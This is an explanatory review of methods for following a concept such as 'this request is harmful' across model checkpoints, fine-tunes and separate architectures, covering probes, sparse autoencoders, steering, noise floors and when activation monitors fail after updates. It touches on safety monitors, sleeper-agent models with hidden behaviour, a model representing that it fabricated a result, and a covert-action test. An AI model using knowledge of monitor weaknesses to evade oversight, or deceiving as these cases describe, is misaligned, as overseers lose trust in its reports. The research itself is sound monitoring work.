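# Tracking the Same Concept Across Model Checkpoints, Fine-Tunes and Architectures

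## Concepts inside models and why they are hard to follow

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one fragment at a time. To do this, the network computes many intermediate numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to ideas a person would recognise, such as that a statement is false, a request is harmful, or a refusal is coming. Tracking a concept across models means finding such a pattern in one model and establishing whether, and where, another model has it. The other model may be a later save from the same training run, a further-trained version, or a network built separately from scratch. The question comes up often because developers replace their models every few months, and both developers and outside auditors now use internal patterns to screen for misuse and to check how a model reaches its answers.

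### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Much of the research uses the concept "this request is harmful". To process a request, a model first splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers whose fixed length is the model's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the model's depth. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers.

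A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), a study of how models recognise harmful requests and how they come to refuse them, splits the step into two additions. If xₗ is the vector at one token's position as it enters layer l, then

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ is the update from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from other tokens, and mₗ is the update from the MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is its value at one layer for one position, so 4,096 numbers in the case of Llama-3.1-8B. After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

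Usually no single one of those 4,096 numbers represents harmfulness, so researchers find the concept by comparing prompts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests with alarming words in both groups. One safe request asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. Subtracting the average activation over the safe requests from the average over the unsafe ones gives a vector that points from the safe group to the unsafe group. This vector serves as the direction for "this request is harmful". In an imaginary model of width 2, suppose unsafe requests average (4, 3) and safe ones average (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

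The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent concepts as distinct directions in activation space (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*). If so, how far an activation extends along a single direction measures how much of that concept it contains. This assumption works well enough to build tools on, but it may still fail for particular concepts. Tsatsos warns that a linear reader of one layer can miss information that a model encodes non-linearly or spreads over several layers.

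### Reading a concept with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation and returns a score for the concept. In the linear case the score is w·x + b, which means each number in the activation is multiplied by a weight, the products are added up, and an offset is added. With the direction above as the weights and no offset, the average harmful request scores 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8 and the average harmless one −0.2. Many probes learn their weights from labelled examples by logistic regression instead of taking the difference of averages. A few hundred examples are enough. Running a probe takes almost no extra compute, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. Google DeepMind uses probes to detect misuse in the public versions of its Gemini models (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

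A system that acts on a probe's score needs a threshold above which it flags the request. Suppose a probe gives three harmful requests the scores 2.1, 0.9 and 0.3, and three harmless ones 0.5, −0.4 and −1.2. With the threshold at 0, the system flags all the harmful requests and one of the three harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lowers that rate to zero, but the system then misses one harmful request. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one. Here the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

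Now suppose that in the next version of the model every score is lower by 1. The order has not changed, so the AUC is still 0.89, but at the old threshold of 0 the probe catches only one harmful request in three. A probe can therefore keep its AUC in a new model and still miss most harmful requests.

A probe threshold chosen on one dataset can work poorly on another, even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set thresholds to catch 90% of the unsafe requests in XSTest, but on toxic prompts from a different benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes caught only 19% to 34%, depending on the model. False-positive rates also vary widely with the choice of harmless prompts. At their default threshold, the same probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of benign requests that sound dangerous. Kramár and colleagues faced this problem in cybersecurity, where attackers' prompts closely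 resemble defenders', and they gave the most weight to false positives on benign traffic when choosing a threshold.

On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes for "harmful" reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for a classifier given only the text of the prompt, so the probes detect more than vocabulary. On OR-Bench, the probes' AUCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier's fell to 0.64. The probes therefore respond partly to the appearance of harm, and anyone who follows such a probe into a new model is tracking a mixture of harm and its appearance.

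### Dictionaries, steering and ablation

Training a probe requires someone to name the concept beforehand and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires neither. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, each f is how strongly that item fires on the input, b is a constant, and training forces nearly all the f's to be zero on any given input. An item, together with its direction and firing pattern, is called a feature. The dictionary has many more items than the activation has numbers because models seem to pack more concepts into a layer than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a crosscoder, a variant that covers two models at once, with a dictionary of 131,072 features, of which about 200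 fire at a time. People or other language models then name a feature after looking at the texts on which it fires. A feature for harmful requests could turn up without anyone having looked for it, or the concept could be split across several features, say one for weapons and another for fraud.

Probes and dictionaries describe activations. Steering and ablation change them while the model is running. To steer, one adds a multiple of a direction: adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the activation (4, 3) gives (5.2, 4.6), and its harmfulness score rises from 4.8 to 6.8. Ablation subtracts whatever the activation has along the direction,

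x′ = x − (x·d)d

which turns (4, 3) into (1.12, −0.84). It turns the harmless average (1, −1) into exactly the same point, so that no later layer of the toy model could tell the two apart.

Such interventions test whether the model uses the information a probe reads, which the probe alone cannot show. Jiralerspong and Bricken could switch censorship of politically sensitive topics on and off in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B by steering a feature they had labelled "CCP alignment" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). A concept that is readable from the activations may have no such effect. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* therefore measures the recognition of harm and the writing of a refusal separately. An auditor who has found a direction for "this request is harmful" has not necessarily found the one that makes the model decline.

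### Checkpoints, fine-tunes and separately trained models

How hard it is to follow a direction from one model to another depends on how the models are related. The usual measure of how far the direction has moved is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) it is 0.96, an angle of about 16°.

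The easiest comparison is between checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during a single training run. They have the same width, depth and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and the weights change only a little between neighbouring checkpoints. In checkpoints from reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards good answers, Tsatsos found that a prompt's activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base model. Checkpoints far apart in a long run are harder to compare because the concept may not have formed yet in the earliest ones.

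A model and its fine-tunes, which are versions trained further on new data, form a lineage. The architecture normally stays the same and each fine-tune starts from its parent's weights, but the changes can be large. Tsatsos studied four base models and two descendants of each, a chat model and a "distilled" model trained on 800,000 examples curated with the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 34° in the chat models and by 31° to 35° in the distilled ones. In the distilled models, 38 control directions unrelated to safety had turned by comparable amounts, so this looks like general drift rather than a specific effect of distillation on harmfulness. Despite this drift, the base model's probe lost at most 0.011 of its AUC on XSTest when applied without any change (a frozen probe).

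Models that different teams trained independently are the hardest case. Alpman and Altun (2026) worked with six of them in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers of width 2,560 and Gemma-4-12B has 48 layers of width 3,840, so a probe with 2,560 weights cannot take a Gemma activation as input. Layer 20 of one also does not correspond to layer 20 of the other, so Alpman and Altun matched layers by relative depth, taking the one about 60% of the way up in each model. Two models' tokenizers may also split the same sentence at different places, which leaves no one-to-one pairing of token positions. Jiralerspong and Bricken had to group tokens into matching stretches of text before they could compare activations.

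### Why the coordinates do not carry over

Equal dimensions would not solve the problem. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, two of the models Alpman and Altun studied, both have 32 layers of width 4,096. A probe trained on Llama will therefore run on OLMo's activations without an error, but there is no reason to expect its score to mean anything.

The reason is a symmetry. A layer reads the residual stream by multiplying it with a matrix of weights, W. Rotate every vector in the stream by a rotation R, and adjust every reading matrix to undo the rotation first, so that W becomes WRᵀ. The layer then computes WRᵀRx = Wx, just as before. If the parts that write to the stream rotate their output in the same way, the model gives identical answers to every prompt while all its activations have changed. (Llama-type models also rescale the vector before each reading. Rotation leaves its length alone, so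 the argument survives once the per-coordinate scaling factors have been merged into the weights.)

In the toy model, a quarter turn takes the harmful average from (4, 3) to (−3, 4) and the harmless one from (1, −1) to (1, 1). The old direction (0.6, 0.8) now gives both a score of 1.4, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. The concept is still fully intact, because the rotated direction (−0.8, 0.6) gives the original scores of 4.8 and −0.2. An auditor who ran only the old probe would wrongly report that the model no longer represents harmfulness. A refit probe, trained afresh on the new model, would find it.

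Training starts from random weights, and the objective doesn't favour any orientation of the internal axes, so a second run from a different random start can produce an equally good model with rotated axes. In practice, the axes are not wholly arbitrary, because common training algorithms adjust each coordinate at its own rate and real residual streams contain a few coordinates with abnormally large values. Two independent models may also differ by more than a rotation. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) lists training data, training goals and architecture among the things that shape a system's representations. When Jiralerspong and Bricken built a synthetic test for their method, they imitated the mismatch between architectures with a random linear map and a shift. This is a reasonable stand-in, but it assumes that both models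 arrange their shared concepts in the same way.

A fine-tune, by contrast, inherits its parent's axes, because training adjusts the existing weights and nothing pushes the whole space to rotate at once. This fits an earlier result that Tsatsos cites from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who built "sleeper agents", models with deliberately hidden bad behaviour. The directions that exposed them carried over between models from the same base but not between different bases.

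A rotation preserves the arrangement of the points, so the two averages in the toy model are 5 apart before and after the turn. Muttenthaler and colleagues distinguish two ways of using this. One is to measure how similar the arrangements in two systems are. The other is to bring both systems into a shared space, as neuroscientists do with the brain responses of different people. Only the second gives an auditor a direction to use in the new model, since even a high similarity score does not identify the harmfulness direction there.

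### What carries over from one version to the next

Regulators and developers both let findings about one model count towards another. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators assess a model, unless they have already shown it to be comparably safe to another model or cannot find an evaluator. The evaluators' access may include the model's activations.

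Anthropic relies partly on evidence about earlier models when it assesses the risks of new ones. In September 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights but have different levels of safeguards. In the *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Anthropic wrote that the core argument about misalignment risk from its August *Risk Report* (2026) on earlier models "largely still" applied, with amendments: the new model did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as an earlier one on one test of acting covertly, and the alignment evidence was somewhat weaker because staff had used the model for less time. The *Risk Report* also bases one of its own claims on "experience with prior Anthropic models".

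A probe on Fable 5.1's activations screens all of the model's traffic for cyber misuse and passes what it flags to a second classifier, so the safeguard depends on the probe fitting the deployed model. Anthropic also examined activations for thoughts the model had not put into words, and found cases where they seemed to represent the fact that it was making up a result. Those activations all came from an early snapshot of the model, so the findings hold for the version customers use only if the underlying representations lasted through the rest of training.

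## Defining "same concept" and measuring what chance produces

To decide whether a representation has lasted through training, an auditor first has to settle what counts as the same representation. A feature has both a firing pattern and a direction, and either can change without the other. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) treats them as separate properties over a training run, in which firing patterns settle before directions. How well a probe can read the concept and how much it influences behaviour can also change independently, which gives four tests of sameness:

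1. Firing. The feature, or the probe's score, is high on the same inputs in both models. The usual measure is the correlation between the two sets of values over many inputs.
2. Direction. After alignment of the two activation spaces, the vectors point the same way, as measured by cosine similarity. Models in one lineage often need no alignment.
3. Readability. A refit probe on the new model separates labelled examples as well as the original probe did on the old one, as measured by AUC.
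4. Effect. Steering along the direction, or ablating it, changes the behaviour of both models in the same way.

Two probes can both reach an AUC of 0.9 and make their mistakes on different prompts, so equal readability does not imply that the probes fire on the same inputs. The tests also support claims of different strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on a six-level scale. The lowest-level claim is only that the activations contain the feature, while the highest-level claim explains how the network computes its answer. A successful probe is evidence only for the lower levels, and the upper ones require an intervention.

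### Cases where the tests disagree

Two features can have exactly the same direction and still do different things. Li showed this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) with vision encoders, networks that turn an image into vectors layer by layer. Li copied an SAE and shuffled the weights that determine when each feature fires, but left the directions unchanged, so each feature and its counterpart in the copy had a cosine of 1. Li then ablated a feature, separately ablated its counterpart, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the change from ablating the original feature. None of the 640 shuffled pairs passed.

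Conversely, a concept can stay readable and useful while its direction changes. Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, studied a vision model before and after fine-tuning to recognise individual gorillas. Probes could read an animal's sex about equally well in both versions, but the sex directions in the two versions' last layers had a cosine of only about 0.25, an angle of roughly 75°. The fine-tuned model still used the concept, since steering along its sex direction often made it match a photograph to gorillas of the opposite sex. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows theoretically that the hidden layers of a simple linear network can drift while the function it computes stays fixed, and that a decoder fitted at the start soon fails.

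Equal effects also don't imply equal directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, built two steering vectors for each of five traits, such as politeness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. One was the difference between average activations, and the other was the direction in which activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores of the resulting texts differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This is partly because later layers are insensitive to some directions, so adding one of these to a steering vector hardly changes the output. However, the experiment compares the two vectors only with each other, so two vectors that both did very little would also look equivalent.

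Finally, features can fire alike but have different effects. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary for four language models from different families. For the median feature, firing correlated at about 0.79 between models. Scores for the features' effects on the output correlated at only 0.48. The firing correlation is partly a product of the method, because training pushed the models to select the same features but did not reward equal effects. The lower correlation for effects suggests that models can recognise the same thing but use it partly differently.

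### From four tests to a verdict

Auditors usually report the result as a single word, such as "persists" or "vanished". The table shows which pattern of results on the four tests corresponds to each verdict.

| Verdict | Fires on the same inputs | Same direction after alignment | Readable by a refit probe | Same effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moved | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, along the new direction |
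| Readable but no longer used | Usually | Yes or no | Yes | No |
| Split into several features | Each piece on some of them | Partly | Yes | Only when all pieces change together |
| Vanished | No | No counterpart | No, near guessing | No |

If a frozen probe fails on the new model, the concept may have "moved" or "vanished", and only refitting the probe can distinguish the two. The "readable but no longer used" case matters because many monitoring tools test only whether a concept is readable. For example, a probe for harmful requests could keep its AUC in a model that no longer refuses any of them.

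A direction that turns with the whole space counts as persisting, because alignment undoes the turn. A concept has "moved" if its position relative to other concepts changed. The raw cosine of 0.25 in the gorilla model could reflect either, so one has to measure how far unrelated directions turned to tell which happened.

A "split" may come from the dictionary rather than the model. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on the same small language model and found that a single "baseball" feature in one corresponded to separate features for team names, pitching and field positions in another. In two dictionaries trained on the same image model, the smaller had one feature for golden retrievers, while the other, four times larger, had six, for details such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. Splitting doesn't explain every failed match, however. When Li let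 up to eight features of the second SAE stand in for one feature of the first, at most five more pairs out of 2,560 passed.

### The noise floor

All four tests show some disagreement even when nothing has changed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training recipes, compares the problem to calibrating a ruler, where one measures the same object twice before claiming that two objects differ in length. The equivalent for models is to run the whole method twice on the same model with different random seeds. The disagreement between the two runs is the noise floor.

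Two SAEs can differ substantially even when only the random seed changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed that sets the starting weights. An SAE's features come in no particular order, so they paired the features one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this separately for the encoder vectors, which determine when each feature fires, and the decoder vectors, which are the features' directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

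Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,072 features, 30% were shared. Even with nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so a single SAE misses concepts that another would find.

Later studies report more favourable results. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a mean cosine of 0.80 between paired features on Pythia-160M by choosing the type of SAE and its settings for consistency. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average. About 52% of features came back in nearly every run and 10% in almost none.

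These figures are not directly comparable because the match rules differ. Gerasimov and colleagues required a cosine of 0.7 in the decoder direction only, while *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures of agreement for the same pair of SAEs. Dictionary size also matters. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match in a second seed was 91.8% for dictionaries of 512 features, 87.0% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768, although the largest also allowed twice as many features to fire at once. The noise floor is therefore valid only for the match rule, dictionary size and training data that produced it.

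Shared starting weights can also bias the comparison. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think an earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers probably depended on this.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two SAE runs on the old model match 40% of their features, and that a run on the old model and a run on the new one match 45%. The 45% is not evidence that the model changed, because two runs on the same model match no better. It doesn't prove that the model stayed the same either, because the method can't track most individual features even in an unchanged model. An auditor who knew only the 45% figure might wrongly report that 55% of the model's features had changed.

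The same reasoning applies to a single feature. If a deception feature reappears in 40% of runs on the old model (again an invented figure), one run on the new model will miss it 60% of the time even if nothing has changed. Three independent runs will all miss it with probability 0.6³, or 22%, and it takes six straight misses to bring that probability below 5%. For a feature that reappears in 95% of runs, the probability of a single miss is 5%.

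### Which features are unstable

The features an auditor cares about may be among the less stable ones, because deception and dangerous capabilities are presumably rare in ordinary training text. Song and colleagues found that paired features had a mean cosine similarity of 0.96 if they fired very often and only 0.51 if they were among the rarest.

A model can still represent a concept when the matching SAE feature is missing. Gerasimov and colleagues found that although unstable features seldom reappeared individually, together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. If several concepts lie close to a single plane, an SAE can describe that plane with many different sets of directions, and which set it learns depends on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data, where features that shared a two-dimensional subspace reappeared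 about 25% of the time and the others almost always did. In such cases, a refit probe may still detect the concept even though no feature in the new dictionary matches it.

Even a matched feature may not do the same thing. In Li's three experiments with separately trained SAEs, only 12%, 41% and 70% of the pairs matched by direction had the same effect when ablated. Li's formula for how much two features differ in what they add to a layer helps to explain why:

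error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the directions, ρ is the cosine between the firing patterns, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Li sets the error limit at 0.25. For any r, the error is at least 1 − (cρ)², so a pair can pass only if cρ is at least 0.87. At the usual threshold of c = 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even if ρ = 1. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore a reasonable sign that two features are related, but too low to show that they are interchangeable. The formula covers only the edited layer. In one pair, the features agreed at that layer but had different effects on the output, and the difference persisted on new images.

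Choi and colleagues scored seven methods separately on directions and firing. Their own method did best, averaging 0.84 for directions and 0.78 for firing across seeds. One older method came close on directions but did much worse on firing, so a study that reports only cosines can make a dictionary look more reproducible than it is.

### What a cosine looks like by chance

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that one unit vector lies along the first axis, its cosine with a second, random unit vector is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/n. The cosine has a mean of 0, so its standard deviation is 1/√n. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

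A cosine of 0.3 is thus 19 standard deviations above chance, so the two directions are related. But they are far from the same. The angle between them is about 73°, and if both have length 1, steering by one unit along the new one raises the old probe's score by only 0.3.

Comparisons of what paired features mean support this reading. Song and colleagues had a language model rate how similar the features in each pair were in meaning. Pairs with cosines between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1 out of 10, and pairs above that range averaged 8.3. One pair in Paulo and Belrose's data had a cosine of 0.44, about 12 standard deviations above chance in a model of width 768, but one feature fired on abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations and the other on punctuation marks.

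The figure of 0.016 also understates the similarity that chance can produce. The best match among 131,072 random directions will have a cosine of about 0.07. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, accounts for this by matching two random dictionaries of the same size and using their mean cosine as the reference. Real activations also spread unevenly across dimensions. If they effectively filled only 100 of the 4,096, the standard deviation would be 0.1, and a cosine of 0.3 would be three standard deviations above chance instead of 19. Directions for unrelated concepts in the same models are a better baseline because they have the same uneven spread.

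### Controls to fix in advance

With so many thresholds and match rules available, researchers can easily find one afterwards that gives the answer they hoped for. Li fixed the pass mark and the main controls before taking measurements and labelled every later analysis as such. *PhysSAE* went further and stored a timestamped fingerprint of its analysis code, which included the predictions and thresholds, before training the networks for the final test.

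An audit needs at least five controls. Random directions show what result the method gives when there is nothing to find. In Li's experiments, none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had random directions. Unrelated concepts show how much of a change is general drift, and Tsatsos measured 38 such control directions in distilled models. A second seed gives the noise floor. Held-out prompts show whether a probe has only memorised its examples, and they should differ from those examples in kind as well as in wording. Nolting and colleagues, for instance, tested their probes on gorillas that appeared in neither the probes' training data nor the fine-tuning data.

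The fifth control is a model with a planted change, and it is the only control that shows whether a method can detect a real difference. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several methods of comparing a model with its fine-tune on ten models with known, deliberately trained changes. A method passed on a model if it found a feature that steering confirmed as relevant to the change. The new method passed on all ten models and an older one passed on six, so finding nothing with the older method on another model would be weak evidence that nothing had changed.

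## Running the old probe on the updated model

Within a lineage, the test that requires the least work is to run the frozen probe on the updated model and check whether it still separates the labelled examples. The probe usually needs no conversion, but its AUC is hard to interpret alone. A low AUC could mean that the concept has moved or that it has vanished, and a high one could mean that the probe responds to little more than the words of the prompt. Auditors can resolve most of this ambiguity by running two more classifiers on the same prompts, a probe refit on the updated model and a baseline that uses only the text.

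### What to compare the frozen probe with

Freezing a probe means keeping its weights, layer, token positions and prompt format the same. The means and standard deviations that many probes use to put every coordinate on a common scale must also stay fixed, because recomputing them on the new model corrects for part of the change. Tsatsos kept the base model's values. All the models received the prompts as plain text, without the markers that normally surround chat messages, so a base model and its descendants processed exactly the same tokens.

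The text-only baseline in that study was a logistic regression on how often each sequence of three to five characters occurred in a prompt. Such a baseline matters because harmful and harmless examples often use different words. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) found public safety datasets on which a probe was almost perfect after only 32 labelled examples. They built six harder datasets from pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. One pair has a true statement that a man served in the US Army and a false copy that replaces the Army with the Marine Corps. A text-only baseline can also make a good result less impressive. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a frozen probe for harmful prompts had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.94 after fine-tuning on a few examples, but a classifier that used only the words reached 0.81.

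A refit probe needs enough labels to be a fair test. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels, and fitted a formula for the error, 1 − AUC:

error = F + (0.5 − F) × B / (B + D√N)

N is the model's size in billions of parameters, D is the number of labels, and F is the lowest error the probe can reach on a model of that size. For judging whether statements are true in Qwen2.5 models, F = 0.15 × N^(−0.22) and B = 3,400. The AUC ceiling for a 7-billion-parameter model is therefore about 0.90. The formula gives an AUC of 0.86 with 10,000 labels but only 0.58 with 300, which an auditor could easily mistake for a missing concept. These figures are for a large probe that reads every layer. A probe on one layer and one token has about a thirtieth as many weights and needs fewer labels to approach its ceiling, which helps to explain how Tsatsos obtained good probes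 from 450 prompts. Auditors can check for a labeling problem by training a probe on the old model with the same examples. If that probe fails too, the labels are the likely problem.

The table gives the usual reading of each combination, where "high" means close to what the probe achieved on the old model.

| Frozen probe | Refit probe | Text-only baseline | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Clearly lower | The concept is still readable with the old probe |
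| Low | High | Clearly lower | The concept has moved, and the old probe misses it |
| Low | Low | Low | The concept may have vanished from this layer, or the refit probe had too few labels |
| High | Low | Low | The refit probe is faulty, since the old one shows that the concept is readable |
| High or low | High | About as high | The prompts cannot separate the concept from its vocabulary |

In the last case, a refit probe would probably succeed on any competent language model, because activations carry information about the words in the prompt whether or not the model has the concept.

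Refitting also adds a source of error. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes truth probes trained on cases where a model dealt with an ally and tested on cases where it dealt with a rival, whom it often deceived. Under one set of instructions, a frozen probe and a refit probe both scored 1.000 on held-out ally cases, but on the same rival cases the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refit one 0.080, almost a perfect reversal. The activations were identical, so the difference came entirely from the fitting. A frozen probe is not always better, but this example shows why an auditor should report both results. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, also found that frozen and refit accuracy changed differently during post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant.

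### Large turns with small losses

Most of Tsatsos's results for the four base models and their descendants belong in the first row of the table. To make the test harder, Tsatsos split the XSTest prompts into eight groups, keeping safe prompts with their unsafe counterparts, and scored each probe on a group it had not been trained on. Each AUC below is averaged over the eight groups, and the angle is how far the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned.

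| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: frozen / refit | Angle | Chat: frozen / refit | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 / 0.881 | 35° | 0.872 / 0.899 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 / 0.930 | 35° | 0.925 / 0.948 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 / 0.923 | 31° | 0.926 / 0.951 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 / 0.958 | 31° | 0.938 / 0.948 | 17° |

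Updating the model changed the frozen probes' AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027. On the OR-Bench prompts, which were not in the probes' training data, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The angle between the old and new directions didn't predict the change in AUC, so measuring it is a poor substitute for running the probe.

All eight refit probes scored higher than the original probe did on the base model, which suggests that the later models separate the two kinds of prompt slightly better. The frozen probe captured only part of this gain. For example, on the Qwen2.5-14B chat model, the frozen probe improved by 0.027 on XSTest while the refit probe improved by 0.052, and on OR-Bench the refit probe scored 0.06 higher than the frozen one. An auditor who checks only whether the old probe got worse would miss that a refit probe works better.

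The 38 control directions provide the evidence that these turns reflect general drift. Tsatsos made 35 of them by splitting the eight prompt groups into halves in every possible way. The other three were based on whether a prompt began with "How", whether it contained a capitalised word after the first, and whether it was longer than the median. In three of the distilled models, the safety direction turned slightly more than all 35 split directions, and in the fourth it turned slightly less. The prompt-length direction turned more than the safety direction in every model.

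The few abnormally large coordinates of the residual stream can dominate the cosine of such an angle. With unscaled activations, the cosine for the Qwen2.5-Math-7B pair ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts Tsatsos left out. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model removed most of this instability.

However, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of benign but harmful-sounding prompts on the distilled models, up from an already high 29% to 42% on the base models.

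### Why a turned direction stays readable

A probe's score depends only on how far an activation extends along the probe's own direction. Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts form two round clouds of the same size, and that the distance between their centres is d times the standard deviation within each cloud. A probe that points straight from one centre to the other then has

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

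where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If an update turns the line between the centres by an angle θ and the probe stays where it was, the probe sees the centres at a distance of only d × cos θ. The clouds are round, so their spread along the probe's direction doesn't change.

The cosine falls slowly at first. A refit probe with an AUC of 0.92 has a d of about 1.99. After a turn of 30°, the frozen probe keeps 87% of that distance and its AUC is 0.89. Its AUC is 0.76 at 60° and 0.64 at 75°. It drops to guessing only at 90°, the quarter turn in the earlier toy model. The turns Tsatsos measured were all in the range where the frozen probe loses little AUC.

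On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the cosines of the angles (0.82 to 0.86) would suggest. This is probably because a trained probe does not point exactly from one average to the other, and part of the turn was at right angles to the probe, where it does not affect the score. However, the pattern is based on four models and did not appear consistently in the chat models.

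### Updates that do break probes

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reached a much less favourable result. The study covered two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and twelve ways of updating them. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes less memory to run. The other seven used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In three of the seven, Duan merged the additional weights into the original model. One of the seven was QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model. With four concepts, six layers and five probes for each combination, this produced 2,520 comparisons of a frozen probe's AUC before and after an update.

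Before the full run, Duan defined a "big drop" as a loss of at least 0.05 in AUC and an "operational failure" as a final AUC below 0.70. After quantization, 1.9% of the 840 comparisons showed a big drop and none ended in operational failure. Big drops occurred in 43% of comparisons with LoRA, whether or not the additional weights were merged, and in 54% with QLoRA. About one comparison in seven ended in operational failure after each kind of fine-tuning. Quantization is designed to preserve what the model computes, and it apparently also preserves the activations that a probe reads.

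The damage also depended heavily on the concept. The table combines all twelve updates.

| Concept | Median AUC before | Median change | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text contains personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Prompt is harmful | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| Situation has high stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Prompt calls for refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

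Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow concept, close to the surface of the text, and that a model may represent it along directions that fine-tuning easily shifts. Two of the seven fine-tunes also trained the models to rewrite text without personal information, which probably changed the representation that the probe was reading.

In most cases the concept had moved. Duan refitted probes for 42 of the comparisons, and the median refit probe recovered 98% of the lost AUC.

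Duan trained a predictor to guess which probes would fail, using information available before the update, such as the concept, the layer and how well the old probe separated its examples. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, choosing them with this predictor caught up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives did. When trained on one of the two models and tested on the other, the predictor did little better than simple averages, so its value for a third model is uncertain.

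### Why the two studies seem to disagree

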